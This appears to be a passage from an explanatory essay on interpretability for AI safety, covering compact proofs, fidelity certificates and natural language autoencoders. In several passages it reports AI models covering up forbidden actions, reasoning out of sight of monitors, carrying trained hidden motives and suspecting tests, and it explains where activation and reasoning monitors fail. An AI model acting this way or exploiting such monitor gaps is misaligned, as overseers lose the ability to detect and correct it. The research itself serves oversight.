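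This advice works when people notice the trouble. A programmer can see that a query is slow and investigate before much harm is done. But someone who relies on a feature to detect sabotage might not learn that the feature has failed until the sabotage succeeds. The objection is still a good reason to weaken the premise. An explanation can omit detail that isn't fully screened off, as long as researchers know that the detail's effect is small enough or will notice the failure in time.

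Many of the measured leaks may come from poor tools, such as early sparse autoencoders. Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly and now understand most of them, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, the outlook is much better than the autoencoder results suggested. But understanding most neurons doesn't put a limit on their combined effects, and leaks will still depend on the inputs even with better tools.

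Some safety work investigates things that have already happened rather than rare inputs. Lindsey describes a growing need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up a forbidden action. The investigators have the exact input, so they can test an explanation on the case it is supposed to explain. The premise that safety work concerns rare inputs is much stronger for claims about future behaviour, such as a claim that a model has no hidden trigger.

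Few developers would rely on interpretability alone, but how much a second monitor helps depends on whether both monitors miss the same attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they always miss the same ones. Some overlap is plausible because an unusual input that misleads a monitor of the model's activations might also mislead a monitor of its written reasoning.

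The argument is a reason not to treat an explanation as proof that a dangerous mechanism is absent. It is a much weaker objection to claims that a feature exists, influences behaviour, or helped cause a particular incident.

### Predicting everything, or what matters

Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether large networks have good high-level abstractions. On the pessimistic view, every abstraction above the layer of feature directions and simple functions of them is extremely leaky. Understanding the network from that layer would be very hard. Short descriptions of all the low-level parts would not be enough, just as descriptions of individual transistors wouldn't explain a computer program. Pessimists still accept that understanding the low level could help with understanding the high level.

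Optimists find this implausible because people have good abstractions for other complicated things. We can predict and sometimes change the behaviour of humans, animals, companies and markets without describing their smallest parts. It would be surprising if a highly capable AI system were the exception.

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of a good abstraction. The pessimists want one that accurately predicts *all* of a network's behaviour, and they think humans and markets don't have such abstractions either. The optimists would give up some accuracy for better predictions in unobserved situations, especially dangerous ones. They add that even feature directions miss small effects such as rounding errors, and that a description simple enough for a person to understand would miss far more.

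A description can be accurate overall but useless for safety, or less accurate overall but useful for safety. Suppose one request in 10,000 leads to dangerous behaviour. A description that is wrong about only those requests is 99.99% accurate but useless for safety. Another might be wrong about 20% of all requests, mostly because it mispredicts the model's choice of words, but identify 99% of the dangerous ones.

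The optimists' standard is better for safety but harder to test. Researchers can measure overall accuracy by sampling ordinary text. To measure accuracy on dangerous behaviour, they need examples of it, and nobody may have thought of the most worrying ones. Human psychology has an advantage here because people have watched each other in emergencies for thousands of years.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

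A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove how well it performs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the possible lists right.

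Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The other is a mathematical argument that the program never overestimates the accuracy for any weights. A wrong explanation can therefore make the guarantee weak but never false. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of operations the program needs.

The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out what the networks do. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

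This lets a proof skip many cases. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are at most 35, each of the others gets only about 1/480 as much attention as the 40. Copying from them can hardly change the answer, so the program can use the worst values for all three at once instead of checking every combination.

A less drastic shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. The researchers proved that the network gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. Each simpler list keeps the original's largest and last numbers and contains at most one other number from it. For [10, 50, 30, 20], the simpler lists include [10, 50, 10, 20] and [30, 50, 30, 20].

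| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst for small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, but treat related errors as separate | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last row shows how a proof can lose accuracy by treating two errors separately when both depend on the same thing. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 when *y* is 0 and nothing when *y* is 1, while another part does the reverse. Their sum is always 10. But taking the worst case for each part separately combines the first part's value when *y* is 1 with the second part's value when *y* is 0, so the proof guarantees only that the sum is at least 0. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of *y* from one part into the other before finding the worst case.

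More faithful explanations also gave tighter guarantees. Some of the short proofs approximate the attention scores as depending on a single direction, the size of the number. The approximation is close because the main component of the scores is about 620 times as large as the next one. Proofs of the same length tended to give tighter guarantees for the networks where the approximation was closest.

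### Why small errors ruin a proof

The proofs can be thought of as *pessimal ablations*, which set the unexplained parts of a network to whatever values would do the most damage, instead of to zero or typical values. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of a number's position on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so the effect seems not to matter. But unless a proof calculates the effect exactly, it has to allow for the most damage the effect could do.

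Many small errors mostly cancel if their signs are random, but they add up if the signs all agree, as with the altered cat pictures. For 10,000 omitted terms of size 0.01, the total is typically about 1 if the signs are random, and at worst 100. The proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show why the signs won't all agree.

The attention scores come from a product of several matrices. Simplifying the whole product to one direction introduced only a small error. But simplifying some of the matrices separately, and assuming the worst about how their errors would combine when multiplied, gave an error estimate orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

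Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such noise stays small as it passes through a network. If they are right, an explanation could be accurate on almost every input and still not lead to a useful proof. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. This would make the bounds tighter, but they could fail against an attacker who looks for inputs where the errors add up rather than cancel.

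Even the better guarantees leave room for many failures. A minimum accuracy of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong lists, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. A safety guarantee would have to be much tighter, or use a measure other than average accuracy. The method can use any formally defined score, but nobody has a formal definition of "dangerous advice".

The experiment was also tiny. Its networks had no MLP layers and no rescaling of the residual stream, and the researchers chose lists of four numbers because checking every longer list would have taken too much compute. They could shorten the part of the proof about copying only a little, and they say the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight into the networks.

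*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general test of mechanistic explanations, including ones that researchers find by other methods, and cites later work by Wu, Jaburi and others on the approach. The test is attractive because explanations do better on it when they are both accurate and simple. But the many small errors would be a much bigger obstacle for a large language model than they were for a one-layer network.

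### Certificates for averages

Researchers can get tighter guarantees for larger models if they accept a statement about averages. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, starts with how researchers usually test explanations. They run a few thousand interventions, look at results as they come in, perhaps search for failures, and then report one number. That number can mislead if they stopped when the result looked good or tested some kinds of intervention more than others.

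The method requires the researcher to state two distributions in advance, one for the inputs and one for the interventions. Each test then gets a score from 0 to 1, such as 1 when the explanation and the network disagree. To estimate the average score to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong, it is enough to run

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. An accuracy of one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tests, however large the network is.

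This formula applies only if the researcher fixes the number of tests beforehand. Asiaee also gives intervals that stay valid even if the researcher checks the results after every test and stops at any time. The simplest version has a margin of about 2.5 percentage points after 18,400 tests, instead of one. A version that accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

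Researchers can also find failures faster by concentrating on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they reweight the results so that the explanation doesn't look worse on average than it is. For example, if a swap makes up 1% of the stated distribution but the researcher chooses it 50% of the time, each result from that swap counts at 1/50 of its normal weight.

Asiaee applied the method to simplified networks for recognising handwritten digits and to explanations of how GPT-2 small chooses between names. The method certified some explanations as highly faithful, but showed that the data didn't support some apparent differences between methods.

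The results also depended on the choice of interventions. One kind of test swaps each variable in the explanation with some fixed probability. With ten variables, a probability of 0.1 swaps one on average, and a probability of 0.5 swaps five. These two tests measure different things, so a certificate for the first doesn't cover the second. Similarly, a certificate based on English requests doesn't cover French ones.

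A certificate also allows failures within the distribution it covers. An explanation with a certified fidelity of 99% may fail on one test in 100, and those could be the tests that matter most. Certificates are therefore useful for claims that a feature influences or mostly determines a behaviour, where the researcher wants an average, but poorly suited to claims of absence. The compact proofs have the opposite problem, since they cover every input in their range but may guarantee too little.

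### Describing activations in words

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult.

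Lindsey also gives a more urgent reason for the change. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and this method may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that inspect activations could catch misbehaviour that doesn't show up in the written reasoning.

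One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It replaces the dictionary of an ordinary autoencoder with a passage of English. One copy of the language model, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation vector h and writes a description z. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the average of

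‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

small. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so a good deal of detail is still missing.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on summaries that another model had written, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during the main training. The descriptions stayed readable, but a good reconstruction doesn't prove that each sentence is correct.

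Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions in other ways. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to fit "mouse", for example by replacing "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

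This is evidence that the description captured something that influences the rhyme, but not that the description was sufficient or complete. The researchers suggest that the plan might be spread over several tokens, or might matter more at another layer.

The descriptions have also led to explanations that researchers could check outside the network. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and suggested that the model had wrongly identified the user as a native Russian speaker. One question mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They eventually found training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

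Descriptions of what a model believes are harder to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody knows the true rates, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making test inputs more realistic lowered the measured rate, as it should if the descriptions reflect a real suspicion.

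Some descriptions are plainly wrong. They may mention a phrase that isn't in the text, or name a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning as easily.

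Anthropic also tested whether the tool could uncover a secret motive that its researchers had trained into a model. This one motive was behind dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor that couldn't see the training data behind the motive identified it 12% to 15% of the time when the auditor could read the descriptions, and less than 3% of the time when it used other tools.

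This is a big improvement, but when an auditor fails at least 85% of the time, finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and the auditor detects such motives 15% of the time and never reports one falsely. If the auditor finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 46%.

In May 2026, Anthropic considered the method too compute-intensive for large-scale monitoring, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but they weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
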